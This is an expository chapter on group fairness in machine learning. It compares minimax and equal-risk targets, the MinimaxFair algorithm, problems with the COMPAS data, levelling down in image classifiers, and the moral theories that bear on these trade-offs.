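$$d = -\sum_a \lambda_a \nabla r_a, \qquad \lambda \text{ chosen to minimise } \Big\lVert \sum_a \lambda_a \nabla r_a \Big\rVert.$$

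According to *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026), this direction lowers every risk at once until the average gradient is zero.

In the example with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, if the designer starts from the equal-risk prediction of 0.5, both groups gain from a lower prediction. The algorithm therefore reduces it until it reaches 0.4, where going further would hurt group b. Starting from 0, the algorithm raises the prediction to 0.1 and stops. Starting anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, it doesn't move. The starting point therefore determines which group the final classifier favours. Multi-gradient descent works well for repairing an inefficient classifier without hurting either group, but it is a poor way to survey the options. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that one run yields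 a single point rather than the whole front, and that for neural networks even this point may not be efficient. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) extends the method so that the designer can steer it towards a chosen trade-off.

A designer can also train one network for the whole front by making the weights an input. The weights vary at random during training, and the network learns to produce a suitable classifier for each set. Some versions use a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (2025), by Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, uses one to produce classifiers of social media posts. On one dataset, a language model trained only for overall accuracy correctly classified 90.4% of posts by white authors and 84.5% of posts by African American authors.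 The hypernetwork produced a range of trade-offs between overall accuracy and equal accuracy for the two groups. Gupta and colleagues wanted the full range because people often don't know which trade-off they prefer until they see the results. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to data spread across many organisations, each with its own front.

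Both of these papers trace the trade-off between accuracy and a fairness measure, but a designer could use group risks instead. Plug-in estimation does much the same without a hypernetwork, since it can produce a classifier for any weights from one set of estimated probabilities.

Designers who have already chosen a fairness measure don't need to see the whole front. Tanji and colleagues' method, BADR, searches for the weights that minimise a given measure of unfairness. It alternates between improving the classifier for the current weights, estimating how changing the weights would change the classifier, and adjusting the weights accordingly. When the measure is the highest group risk, this is a search for the minimax classifier. Because the classifier always minimises a weighted sum of group risks, BADR cannot level down, even when the measure is the risk gap and levelling down would reduce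 it. This guarantee requires strongly convex losses, as in logistic regression with a standard penalty on large coefficients, and does not extend to deep networks.

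## Recidivism, crime and bicycle hire: lowest worst risk against equal risk

A designer who worries about badly served groups can try to make the highest group risk as low as possible (the minimax target) or to make all group risks equal. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) compares these two targets on records of criminal defendants, bicycle hire and crime rates. It also proposes an algorithm for the minimax target that, unlike APStar, has a proof of convergence.

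### Why no group does better under equal risk

Let $e$ be a classifier that gives every group the same risk $c$, and let $m$ be a minimax classifier from the same set. No classifier in the set has a lower highest risk than $m$, so for every group $g$,

$$r_g(m) \;\le\; \max_j r_j(m) \;\le\; \max_j r_j(e) \;=\; c \;=\; r_g(e).$$

Every group therefore does at least as well under $m$ as under $e$. The proof works for any loss, any number of groups and any difference in noise. It explains why R was better than U for both groups in the table of six classifiers.

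If $e$ is on the front, $m$ can't dominate it, so $m$ must also give every group a risk of $c$. Any equal-risk classifier on the front is therefore a minimax classifier. If no classifier on the front gives equal risks, a policymaker who insists on equality can take $m$ and worsen its predictions for every group whose risk is below the highest, until all the risks are equal. Martinez and colleagues show that no equal-risk classifier in the original set gives any group a lower risk than the result. This is still levelling down, which philosophers and lawyers have long criticised, and it normally requires knowing each person's group.

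The comparison holds only between classifiers from the same set. A university that could see group identity had a larger set to choose from. With the reversed test score, that set included an equal-risk classifier that was better for everyone than the minimax classifier without group identity.

### Three or more groups

With two groups, the two targets pick the same point on the front. A move along the front lowers one group's risk and raises the other's. As long as group b has the higher risk, each move in its favour lowers the highest risk and also narrows the gap. Both targets therefore lead to the equal-risk line or, if the front stops short of the line, to the end nearest to it. (This assumes a front without jumps. If the only efficient classifiers have risks of (10, 30) and (29, 8), and lotteries are not allowed, the one on the left has the smaller gap and the one on the right has the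 lower highest risk.)

With three groups, the targets can part:

| Classifier | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Highest risk | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| W | 18 | 15 | 32 | 32 | 17 |

Neither classifier dominates the other. The worst-served group does worse under W than under V, but W has the smaller gap because the lowest risk rises by more than the highest. W is still efficient because group 2 gains. A minimax designer chooses V, and a designer who wants the smallest gap chooses W. Tanji and colleagues object more generally that minimax training guarantees an efficient classifier but has an unpredictable effect on any other fairness measure.

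Several classifiers can also tie for the lowest worst risk. Suppose that groups 1, 2 and 3 have risks of (30, 25, 5) under X and (30, 15, 12) under Y, and that group 3 makes up 80% of the population and the other two 10% each. Diana and colleagues break such ties by overall risk, so they would choose X, at 9.5, over Y, at 14.1. Once the highest risk is at its minimum, this rule gives no further priority to worse-off groups, so group 2 has a risk of 25 instead of 15.

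Most of the same researchers proposed an alternative the same year in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021). Their rule minimises the highest risk, then the second-highest among the classifiers that remain, and so on. It chooses Y. The result is always on the front, since a classifier that dominated it would have had a lower risk at some stage and been chosen instead.

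Two classifiers cannot tie when every group's risk is strictly convex, because averaging them would produce a better one. Han and colleagues use this argument for a related criterion. Ties are possible with zero-one loss and lotteries.

The lexicographic rule is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose one classifier gives three groups risks of (0.5, 0.5, 0), another gives them (0.502, 0, 0.5), and lotteries between the two are allowed. The rule chooses the first, because only that classifier is minimax. But if a designer estimates the lowest achievable maximum risk as 0.501 instead of 0.5, an even lottery between the two becomes acceptable, with risks of (0.501, 0.25, 0.25). An error of 0.001 therefore changes the risks of the other two groups by 0.25 each. To allow for this, *Lexicographically Fair Learning* uses a looser definition, which accepts a classifier if it satisfies the rule for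 some small error of this kind.

Limiting the second-highest risk directly is also awkward, because a lottery between two classifiers that meet the limit can exceed it. For example, classifiers with risks of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) both have a second-highest risk of zero, but an even lottery between them gives both groups a risk of 0.25. The algorithm instead limits the sum of the two highest risks, then the sum of the three highest, and so on. If two classifiers satisfy these limits, every lottery between them does too.

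### A game between a learner and a regulator

MinimaxFair, the algorithm in *Minimax Group Fairness*, searches for the minimax classifier by simulating a game. One part of the program, the learner, chooses classifiers to make a weighted sum of the group risks low. Another part, the regulator, chooses the weights to make it high. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner trains the best classifier for the current weights, $h_t = \arg\min_h \sum_k \lambda_k\, r_k(h)$.
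2. The regulator multiplies each group's weight $\lambda_k$ by $e^{\eta_t r_k(h_t)}$, so the weights of badly served groups grow fastest.

Each group's weight starts at its share of the records, so the first classifier is the ordinary one. The step size $\eta_t$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns all $T$ classifiers, and each person's prediction comes from one drawn at random.

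The reversed test score shows why the lottery is necessary. The university can follow the score, with risks of (1/4, 2/3), or reverse it, with risks of (3/4, 1/3). Suppose the groups are the same size and the step size is still 1. In round 1 the weights are equal, and following the score has the lower average risk. Group r's share of the weight then drops to 0.397, just low enough that reversing the score is better in round 2. The two groups' total risks are then the same, so the weights are equal again and the cycle repeats. No single round produces a compromise, but an even lottery over the two rules has risks of (1/2, 1/2), which is the minimax point.

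The convergence proof follows the same logic. Let $v$ be the lowest achievable highest risk. The learner's weighted average risk is at most $v$ in every round, because it could always have chosen the minimax classifier. The regulator's updates guarantee that its average result is at most $\varepsilon$ below what it would have got by putting all the weight on the worst-served group from the start. That amount is the lottery's highest group risk, so

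$$\text{highest group risk of the lottery} \;\le\; \text{average weighted risk} + \varepsilon \;\le\; v + \varepsilon.$$

For $K$ groups and a loss between 0 and 1, this takes

$$T = \frac{\ln K}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. With four groups and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 6,900 training runs. Going from four groups to eight raises it only to about 10,400, but halving the tolerance quadruples it. (The formula assumes equal starting weights. A very small group that starts with a very small weight takes longer to catch up.)

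Under a lottery, two defendants with identical records can get different predictions. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, warn that this can be a problem where predictions strongly affect people's lives. If the classifiers give numerical predictions and the loss is convex, a designer can avoid the lottery by averaging the predictions, without raising any group's risk, but this doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions.

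### Capping every group's risk

Insisting on the lowest possible highest risk can be expensive for everyone else. The relaxed version of MinimaxFair lets the designer set a cap $\gamma$ and minimises overall risk while keeping every group's risk at or below it. The learner now minimises

$$\sum_k (p_k + \lambda_k)\, r_k(h),$$

where $p_k$ is the group's share of the records, and the regulator's update is

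$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta_t\,(r_k(h_t) - \gamma),\; 0\big).$$

Each group's extra weight starts at zero, rises while the group's risk is above the cap, and falls while the risk is below it. Running the algorithm with caps between the minimax value and the highest group risk of the ordinary classifier gives a curve of overall risk against highest group risk.

The guarantee is much weaker than for the original version. It requires

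$$T = \frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + 2K\right)^2$$

rounds, or about 250 billion for four groups and a tolerance of 0.01. Nobody could train that many classifiers, so the method is useful only because it does far better in practice than in the worst case.

Both guarantees also assume that the learner finds the best classifier for the weights in every round. A computer can do this exactly for linear regression with squared error, but generally can't for zero-one loss, so Diana and colleagues use cross-entropy both to train logistic regressions and to update the weights. Their guarantees then apply to cross-entropy, while their charts show error rates. They call the algorithm a "principled heuristic" in such cases. In data on 45,211 telephone contacts by a Portuguese bank, with customers grouped by job, the trade-off curves for cross-entropy and zero-one loss had similar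 shapes.

### Results on the three datasets

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Researchers also use the name for a dataset of COMPAS scores and criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica collected from Broward County, Florida. Diana and colleagues used 4,904 of these records to predict who would reoffend within two years, with groups defined by both race and sex.

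The experiments compared MinimaxFair with an earlier algorithm that equalises error rates. That algorithm can require negative weights, which reward a classifier for its mistakes on a group. Logistic regression can't handle negative weights, so both methods used a simpler classifier, which estimates the penalty for each possible prediction with a linear regression and picks the prediction with the lower penalty.

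Under minimax training, the highest group error rate was about 0.325 and the lowest about 0.295. Equalising the error rates raised them all to between 0.38 and 0.39. For every 1,000 people in each group, this added at least 55 wrong predictions in the group that had the highest error rate under minimax training, and at least 85 in the group that had the lowest.

The proof shows why equalising error rates could not help any group, but not why it raised them so much. If each defendant belonged to only one group, worsening the predictions for the better-served groups would have equalised the error rates at 0.325. But each defendant belonged to both a racial group and a sex, so worse predictions for one racial group would also have raised the error rate for men or women. The equalising algorithm also had no exact method for zero-one loss, so it may have missed better solutions, and an equal error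 rate below the 0.38 it achieved may be possible in these data.

Diana and colleagues also used the relaxed version to limit false positives, meaning people wrongly predicted to reoffend. Minimax alone is pointless here, because a classifier that never predicts reoffending has no false positives. The classifier with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Capping that rate at 0.05 raised the overall error rate to 0.39, and capping it at zero raised the error rate to 0.44. Since a classifier with no false positives can flag hardly anyone, 0.44 is probably close to the share of people recorded as reoffending. If so, the classifier with the 0.05 cap was only about five percentage points more accurate than never predicting reoffending.

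The bicycle data give a cleaner comparison, because linear regression allows exact solutions and the equalising algorithm happened not to need negative weights. The task was to predict how many public bicycles people in Seoul would hire in each of 8,760 hours, with the four seasons as groups. Moving from minimax to equality raised the error for winter and autumn to the level of spring and summer, without lowering the error for spring or summer. Equalising can also make predictions worse for some groups of people and no better for the rest.

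In the Communities and Crime data, the task was to predict the violent crime rate in 1,594 American communities, grouped by their largest racial group. According to Diana and colleagues, ordinary regression had a mean squared error of 0.3 for communities where Black residents were the largest group and 0.005 where white residents were. MinimaxFair reduced the highest group error to just under 0.02. Three groups ended with nearly equal errors, while the error for white communities rose to slightly below theirs, up to four times its original value.

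The starting figure of 0.3 is oddly high. Abernethy and colleagues describe the outcome in this dataset as a number between 0 and 1, so predicting 0.5 for every community would never give a squared error above 0.25. If 0.3 is a misprint for 0.03, the improvement was much smaller than it appears.

For the small datasets, the researchers plotted errors on the same records they used for training. With 133 input columns and only 1,594 communities, a regression can fit a small group partly by memorising it. Diana and colleagues prove that the difference between training error and error on new data depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. They held out a quarter of the records in two larger datasets. For the bicycle data, the errors on the held-out records were almost identical to the training errors. For 50,790 internet connections, the highest group error rose from 0.0022 in training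 to 0.0029 on the held-out records, and a different group had the highest error. Both tests covered only minimax training, so they don't show how large its advantage over equalising the groups' errors would be on new data.

### Later tests and faster algorithms

Abernethy and colleagues compared their own method with the public MinimaxFair code. At each step, their method finds the worst-served group, picks a record from it, and adjusts the model slightly to fit that record better, instead of doing a full training run. For convex losses, they prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. An accelerated version, which reweights all the groups at each step, improves this to $1/T$.

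On Communities and Crime, the two methods performed similarly, and the worst group's loss fell while the other groups' losses typically rose. On COMPAS, with four racial groups and logistic regression, they also reached similar group losses. The accelerated method put all the weight on African American defendants within a few hundred steps. MinimaxFair seemed to be approaching the same weights, but much more slowly, even over 10,000 rounds.

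When one group has all the weight, the minimax classifier is the best available classifier for that group. African American defendants apparently had the highest loss even with that classifier, so the Pareto front for these inputs and this type of classifier probably doesn't reach equal risk. Diana and colleagues observed that minimax solutions generally equalise at least the two highest risks, but this case is an exception.

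Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge the objection that minimax training can focus too much on one hard-to-predict group, often the one with the noisiest outcomes. They suggest sometimes drawing a record from the whole population instead of the worst-served group. The designer chooses how often to do this, and varying the frequency produces a trade-off curve much like that of the relaxed MinimaxFair.

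These reruns support the claim that MinimaxFair finds minimax solutions, but they did not repeat the comparison with equal risk or show that special training is worth the extra effort. *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) proves that ordinary training already gives a minimax classifier if the inputs reveal each person's group and the model is flexible enough to use a different rule for each group. The front is then a single point, as in the test-score example with group identity.

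They tested this on 36 combinations of datasets and groups, including COMPAS and Communities and Crime, with group membership among the inputs. On held-out records, they could rule out that ordinary training's accuracy for the worst-served group was on average more than one percentage point below MinimaxFair's. This held for all five types of model they tried, from logistic regression to neural networks. For logistic regression, however, they could not rule out that ordinary training's cross-entropy was more than 0.01 worse. The comparison also makes ordinary training look too good for neural networks, because MinimaxFair has no guarantee for them and sometimes did very badly.

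For designers who do need minimax training, faster algorithms exist. Much of this work goes by the name of group distributionally robust optimisation, which also means minimising the highest group risk. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (2022) gives a method that learns from randomly drawn records and proves that no other method of this kind can converge faster, except by a constant factor. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, work with a fixed set of records, and the computation their method needs grows in proportion to

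$$\frac{m\sqrt{\bar n \ln m}}{\varepsilon}$$

for $m$ groups with an average of $\bar n$ records each. Halving the tolerance therefore doubles the work, whereas it quadruples the number of training runs in MinimaxFair.

Minimax algorithms can fail as well as run slowly. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) tests algorithms on the minimax problem of Diana and colleagues, using artificial groups with different amounts of noise in their outcomes. All but one of the existing algorithms failed because their numbers grew too large for the computer to handle. The paper's new algorithms, which don't require the designer to choose a step size, solved the problem.

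### COMPAS as a benchmark

The COMPAS result is the most striking of the three, but its data are the most questionable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica mistakenly applied a cutoff date in its two-year files only to people who did not reoffend. The files therefore contain too many reoffenders and overstate the rate of reoffending, which changes the error rate of any classifier trained on them.

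Much of the measured unfairness in COMPAS comes from relying on single models, as Cooper and colleagues found for most of the standard fairness datasets in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). Averaging many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, well below the gaps that much of the literature reports. A comparison of two fairness methods that runs each only once may therefore partly reflect chance.

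Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that the data record arrests, not offences, and that policing differs by neighbourhood and race. Arrests after release can also be observed only for people whom a judge did not detain. Better processing can't fix these problems. They conclude that such datasets are poorly suited to benchmarking, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) cites similar advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods.

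The proof that minimax is at least as good as equality for every group still holds for the recorded outcomes, but a lower recorded risk may not mean better predictions. Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and the police catch all of them in one neighbourhood and half of them in the other. A classifier that predicted reoffending perfectly would have a recorded error rate of zero in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 20% in the other. Minimax training would then put more weight on the lightly policed neighbourhood, and the classifier would learn to predict arrests there instead of reoffending.

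## Image classifiers: when fairness methods make every group worse off

On the COMPAS data, equalising error rates raised them for every group. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in deep neural networks that classify photographs. Nearly all the fairness methods it tested made predictions less accurate for both of the groups it compared.

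The experiments used CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled for attributes such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and "blond hair". Another label, which records whether annotators thought the person was male, defined the two groups. The results below are averages over 13 attributes that earlier researchers had classed as independent of gender.

Most research on these methods reports the recall gap. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, here the share of people with an attribute whom the classifier correctly identifies. Zietlow and colleagues also reported each group's accuracy, and compared every method with a similar network trained without it:

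| Method | Accuracy, better-served group | Accuracy, worse-served group | Recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −0.31 | −0.46 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Predicting attribute and gender jointly | +0.03 | −0.13 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Separate output layer for each gender | −0.62 | −0.59 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Adversarial training to hide gender | −0.51 | −1.44 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
| Adding synthetic images | −0.43 | −0.29 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
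| Penalty on the recall gap | −0.04 | −2.28 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup (penalty along blends of images) | −3.43 | −5.08 | 8.0 → 3.6 |

Six of the seven methods narrowed the recall gap, but all seven lowered accuracy for the worse-served group. Six also lowered accuracy for the better-served group, and the other raised it only very slightly.

Zietlow and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of levelling down, in which the better-served group loses most. That description fits recall under the two penalty methods but not accuracy, because the accuracy gap grew in five of the seven rows. The penalty on the recall gap, for example, widened the accuracy gap from 4.3 points to 6.6. If fairness is measured by the gap in error rates, these five methods are less fair as well as less accurate.

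Two methods look better when judged by recall. Reweighting traded one group's recall for the other's, raising the lower from 57.1% to 59.7% and reducing the higher from 72.3% to 67.4%. Separate output layers raised both, to 66.1% and 75.6%, but also produced more false positives.

### Why the penalties fail

The explanation starts by dividing risk into noise, bias and variance, as Chen, Johansson and Sontag did for the Adult data. A simple model makes many errors even on its training data, mostly because of noise and bias. A fairness constraint can shift those errors from one group to another, and the shift usually carries over to new data.

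A large image network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Zietlow and colleagues therefore treat its bias as zero. They also treat noise as zero, because the dataset has only one label for each image and so contains no disagreement. Only variance remains:

$$\text{risk gap} \approx |V_A - V_B|.$$

Variance shows up on new images, and a constraint on the training images can't reach it. The penalty in the table makes this concrete. It adds to the training loss a multiple of

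$$(\bar f_1 - \bar f_0)^2,$$

where $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_0$ are the average scores that the network gives to people with the attribute in each group. Once the network has memorised the training images, both averages are close to 1 and the penalty is close to zero. The same network may still recognise 74% of one group and 61% of the other in new photographs.

Reweighting has a similar problem. If one network has zero training loss for both groups, it minimises every weighted sum of their losses, so changing the weights doesn't change the solution.

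Almost anything that damages a network can shrink the recall gap, because random guessing gives every group the same recall. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that penalties may add noise to training and that poor synthetic images may mislead the network, but they don't test these mechanisms separately.

I trust the part about variance more than the assumption of zero noise. If two annotators would disagree about whether someone has a "big nose", the label is partly random, even if the dataset doesn't record the disagreement. In a separate experiment with 10,000 training images, accuracy for the worse-served group was 99% for eyeglasses but about 71% for big noses and oval faces. Label noise probably explains some of that difference. The logistic regressions of Tanji and colleagues showed that high capacity isn't necessary either.

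### Synthetic faces for the worse-served group

If variance causes the gap, the remedy is more varied training data. Zietlow and colleagues make it with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator. Their method, g-SMOTE, works as follows:

1. Convert each training photograph into a point in the GAN's internal space, where nearby points correspond to similar faces.
2. Pick a photograph and some of its nearest neighbours with the same label, such as "eyeglasses".
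3. Choose a random point between them.
4. Turn that point back into an image, and give it the same label.

An adaptive version checks each group's performance on held-out images after every training step, then makes new images for whichever group is doing worst.

The only approach in the study that raised the worse-served group's accuracy was g-SMOTE. It raised that group's accuracy from 90.14% to 90.35%, and the other group's from 94.46% to 94.59%. Adaptive g-SMOTE raised the worse-served group's accuracy to 90.36% and left the other group's almost unchanged, at 94.44%. Both versions prevented only about two errors per 1,000 people in the worse-served group. They also lowered that group's recall, from 61.3% to 59.8% with the adaptive step and 58.3% without it.

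RandAugment, a much simpler method that applies random distortions such as rotations and colour changes to the training images, helped more than g-SMOTE. It raised the worse-served group's accuracy from 89.15% to 90.17%, and adding g-SMOTE raised it to 90.33%. The main experiments already used RandAugment, which partly explains why g-SMOTE had so little room to improve accuracy.

The adaptive step had a larger effect when Zietlow and colleagues divided people into four groups, by gender and by whether they had the attribute. Averaged over 32 attributes, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the recall gap between genders fell from 22.0 points to 12.3. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. As with the intensive care patients, defining groups partly by outcome creates a conflict between false positives and false negatives, and extra data did not remove that conflict.

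### A larger test on newer methods

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) repeated the comparison with 13 methods on seven image datasets, including faces, skin lesions and birds. They first tuned ordinary training carefully. For each fairness method, they then looked for a version that did better than ordinary training for both groups on validation data, and used another version only if they found none.

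RandAugment, which nobody designed as a fairness method, was the only one that did at least as well for both groups on every dataset. The results for the other 12, counting each method on each dataset separately, were:

| Result on test data, compared with ordinary training | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both groups did better | 22 |
| Only the worse-served group did better | 9 |
| Only the better-served group did better | 13 |
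| Both groups did worse | 39 |

Both groups were worse off in 47% of the cases, even though the selection procedure favoured versions that harmed neither. For example, when a penalty method called GapReg was used to predict wavy hair in CelebA, the accuracy gap narrowed because accuracy fell more for the better-served group (from 90.5% to 89.1%) than for the other (from 83.8% to 83.2%).

These results support the earlier study but also show that the harm isn't inevitable. FSCL, which trains the network to represent people with the same label similarly regardless of group, helped both groups on four of the seven datasets. Many of the differences are small.

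The claim in the paper's abstract that data augmentation "consistently delivers parity gains" is too strong. RandAugment widened the accuracy gap (or its equivalent for the medical data) on five of the seven datasets, because the better-served group gained more. It improves predictions for both groups but has no particular tendency to make the groups equal.

Tan and colleagues also tested two fairness methods on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Without either method, CLIP identified wavy hair with an accuracy of 83.4% for one group and 67.4% for the other. Both methods lowered accuracy for both groups, one to 82.9% and 67.3%, and the other to 80.1% and 66.4%. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps between groups. Among three sizes of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, the average accuracy gap rose from 3.9 points in the smallest to 7.3 in the largest.

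### The levelling-down objection

Suppose a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one of them goes overboard. If equality is all that matters, it is better for all three to drown than for two to survive. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, take this example from the philosophical literature on the levelling-down objection, which is that a change can't be an improvement if it is better for nobody. Russell, who had also worked on the CelebA study, and his co-authors argue that researchers who measure fairness only by gaps between groups end up with "strict egalitarianism by default", often without meaning to.

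The objection doesn't apply to every loss. The invented table of six classifiers provides an example of each of three different moves, with risks in errors per hundred:

| Move | Risk, group A | Risk, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer along the front (Q to R) | 12 → 16 | 24 → 21 |
| Loss for one group, no gain for the other (R, deliberately spoiled for A) | 16 → 21 | 21 → 21 |
| Loss for both groups (R to U) | 16 → 24 | 21 → 24 |

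In the first move, group B's gain is a reason to accept group A's loss, though people may disagree about whether it is enough. The other two moves narrow the gap without helping anyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to a group's loss unless it is causally necessary to help another group.

A single fairness score can hide whether a gap narrowed because one group did better or because the other did worse. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system flags 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. The hospital flags more borderline Black patients until it catches 70 cases, and decides that going further would cause too many false alarms. It could then equalise recall by no longer flagging ten of the white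 patients who will develop cancer. This would close the 20-point gap, but half of the reduction would come from missing cancers that the system would have caught.

Standard fairness methods tend to help one group and hurt the other because they maximise accuracy subject to equality between the groups. Changing the predictions the classifier is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of those. Raising one group's recall a little and lowering the other's a little therefore usually loses less accuracy than closing the gap by changing only one group's recall. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both helped one sex and hurt the other.

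They propose a minimum rate constraint instead. A hospital might require recall of at least 70% in every group rather than equal recall, so that missing more cancers among white patients would never count as progress. On the Adult data, they raised the share of women predicted to have high incomes to match the share for men, without changing the predictions for men. This reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary equalisation did.

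Whether the men's loss in the ordinary method was necessary depends on whether follow-up care is limited. If a hospital can pay for only a fixed number of follow-up scans, flagging fewer white patients frees scans for Black patients. If it can pay for more, the same change is a needless loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that fairness methods usually don't include information about such limits. Minimum rates therefore work best where a service can expand, and elsewhere they may shift the harm to people the fairness measure leaves out.

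### Replies to the objection

One reply is that equality has value in itself but isn't the only thing that matters. Most egalitarians hold this kind of view, so they can say that drowning all three passengers is better in one respect but much worse overall. In the table, if the groups are the same size, spoiling R for group A raises average risk by 2.5 and closes a gap of 5. Someone who gives the gap more than half as much weight as average risk would accept that. But nobody with such a view would go on to U, which raises both groups' risks by another 3 when the gap is already zero. The view can justify some levelling down, but not a method that damages predictions more than equality requires.

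Another reply is that a service that visibly works worse for one group may signal that the group matters less, and its members may stop trusting it. But levelling down can also be insulting. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. This left Black and white residents equally without public pools, but it expressed contempt for Black residents. By contrast, when Benton County, Oregon, temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone, many people saw it as support for same-sex couples, who could not yet marry.

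So the message depends on who acts and why, which we can't infer from an error rate. Effects on trust are easier to test. If equal error rates lead more Black patients to attend screening and doctors find more cancers as a result, those patients have gained, and the change only looks like levelling down because the loss function leaves out attendance. A hospital could test for this effect before deliberately making its predictions worse.

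A third reply comes from the theorem of Liang and colleagues, which shows that when inputs are group-skewed, someone can consistently prefer a more equal outcome that is worse for both groups. Such a choice need not be confused, but the theorem does not show that it is right. If fairness means equal accuracy, the theorem also does not support four of the seven methods in the CelebA table (reweighting, adversarial training, the recall penalty and FairMixup), because they raised both groups' risks and widened the gap compared with ordinary training.

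Do people actually have such preferences? I would be cautious about the figure of 31% of subjects that Liang and colleagues took from an experiment by Fisman and co-authors. In *Pareto Damaging Behaviors* (2005), Fisman, Kariv and Markovits describe a similar experiment, in which each of 58 people made 50 choices about dividing money with a stranger. After they excluded choices that wasted money for both people, and five subjects who often made them, 29% of the remaining choices were still dominated. That is a share of choices, not of subjects, and many of these choices increased inequality:

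| Who lost money without benefit to the other | Choices | Reduced inequality |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser | 213 | 213 |
| The stranger | 513 | 89 |
| Both, compared with different alternatives | 36 | not reported |

So only 11% to 13% of all 2,636 choices were both dominated and more equal. About a fifth of the subjects (10 of 53) showed signs of disliking inequality. Only 5% of the original 2,900 choices left both people worse off than a single available alternative would have, and five people made most of those choices. The experiment is some evidence that people accept a loss for one side with no gain for the other, but very little evidence that they accept losses for everyone.

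This design also avoids a problem that Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences*, found in earlier experiments, where people who rejected an unfair offer and left both sides with nothing may have wanted revenge rather than equality. Here the stranger had done nothing to provoke the subjects. But the subjects were dividing money between themselves and the stranger, and may choose differently when setting policy for two groups of patients. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv found that roughly equal numbers of Americans put equality first and efficiency first, and that these preferences predicted their political decisions. This is good evidence that many people would accept a costly transfer, but accepting levelling down takes a stronger commitment to equality.

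The last reply is a strategy suggested by Mittelstadt and colleagues. Developers could deliberately lower performance for the better-served group, so that a company can't sell an accurate product until it works for everyone. If that group includes most of the customers, the company has a strong incentive to collect better data. This could work if better data exist, the measure is temporary and the harm falls on the company, but in cancer screening much of the harm would fall on patients.

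Levelling down could also weaken the incentive to improve the classifier. Critics can point to a visible gap, but once both groups' results are equally bad, a report that lists only the gap would show no problem. Publishing each group's error rate keeps up the pressure without harming anyone. Levelling down would create a bad product. Zietlow and colleagues instead recommend judging a classifier by its error rate for the worst-served group and delaying deployment until that rate is low enough.

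### What different moral theories would choose

The priority view, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit described, holds that benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them are. It can favour the same transfers as egalitarianism, but for a different reason. What matters is how badly off people are in absolute terms, and it makes no difference in itself whether others are doing better. For two groups of equal size, a simple version chooses the classifier with the lowest value of

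$$r_A^k + r_B^k, \qquad k > 1,$$

where a larger $k$ gives more priority to the worse-served group. Every reduction in risk counts as an improvement, so this rule never levels down.

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Applied to group risks, it amounts to the minimax rule. A strict egalitarian looks only at the gap. Faced with the six classifiers and the spoiled version of R, these views would choose as follows:

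| View | Aim | Choice (risks of A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Lowest average risk | Q (12, 24) |
| Priority view, $k = 1.5$ | Lowest weighted total | Q (12, 24) |
| Priority view, $k = 2$ | Lowest weighted total | R (16, 21) |
| Difference principle | Lowest highest risk | R (16, 21) or spoiled R (21, 21) |
| Strict egalitarian | Smallest gap | Spoiled R (21, 21) or U (24, 24) |
| Minimum standard of 25 | No risk above 25, then lowest average | Q (12, 24) |

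The simple minimax rule ranks R equal to a version made worse for group A, because group B's risk stays at 21, although the lexicographic rule would forbid the change. A strict egalitarian has no reason to prefer 21 errors in each group to 24 without some concern for accuracy. If accuracy matters, it is hard to see why it should only break ties.

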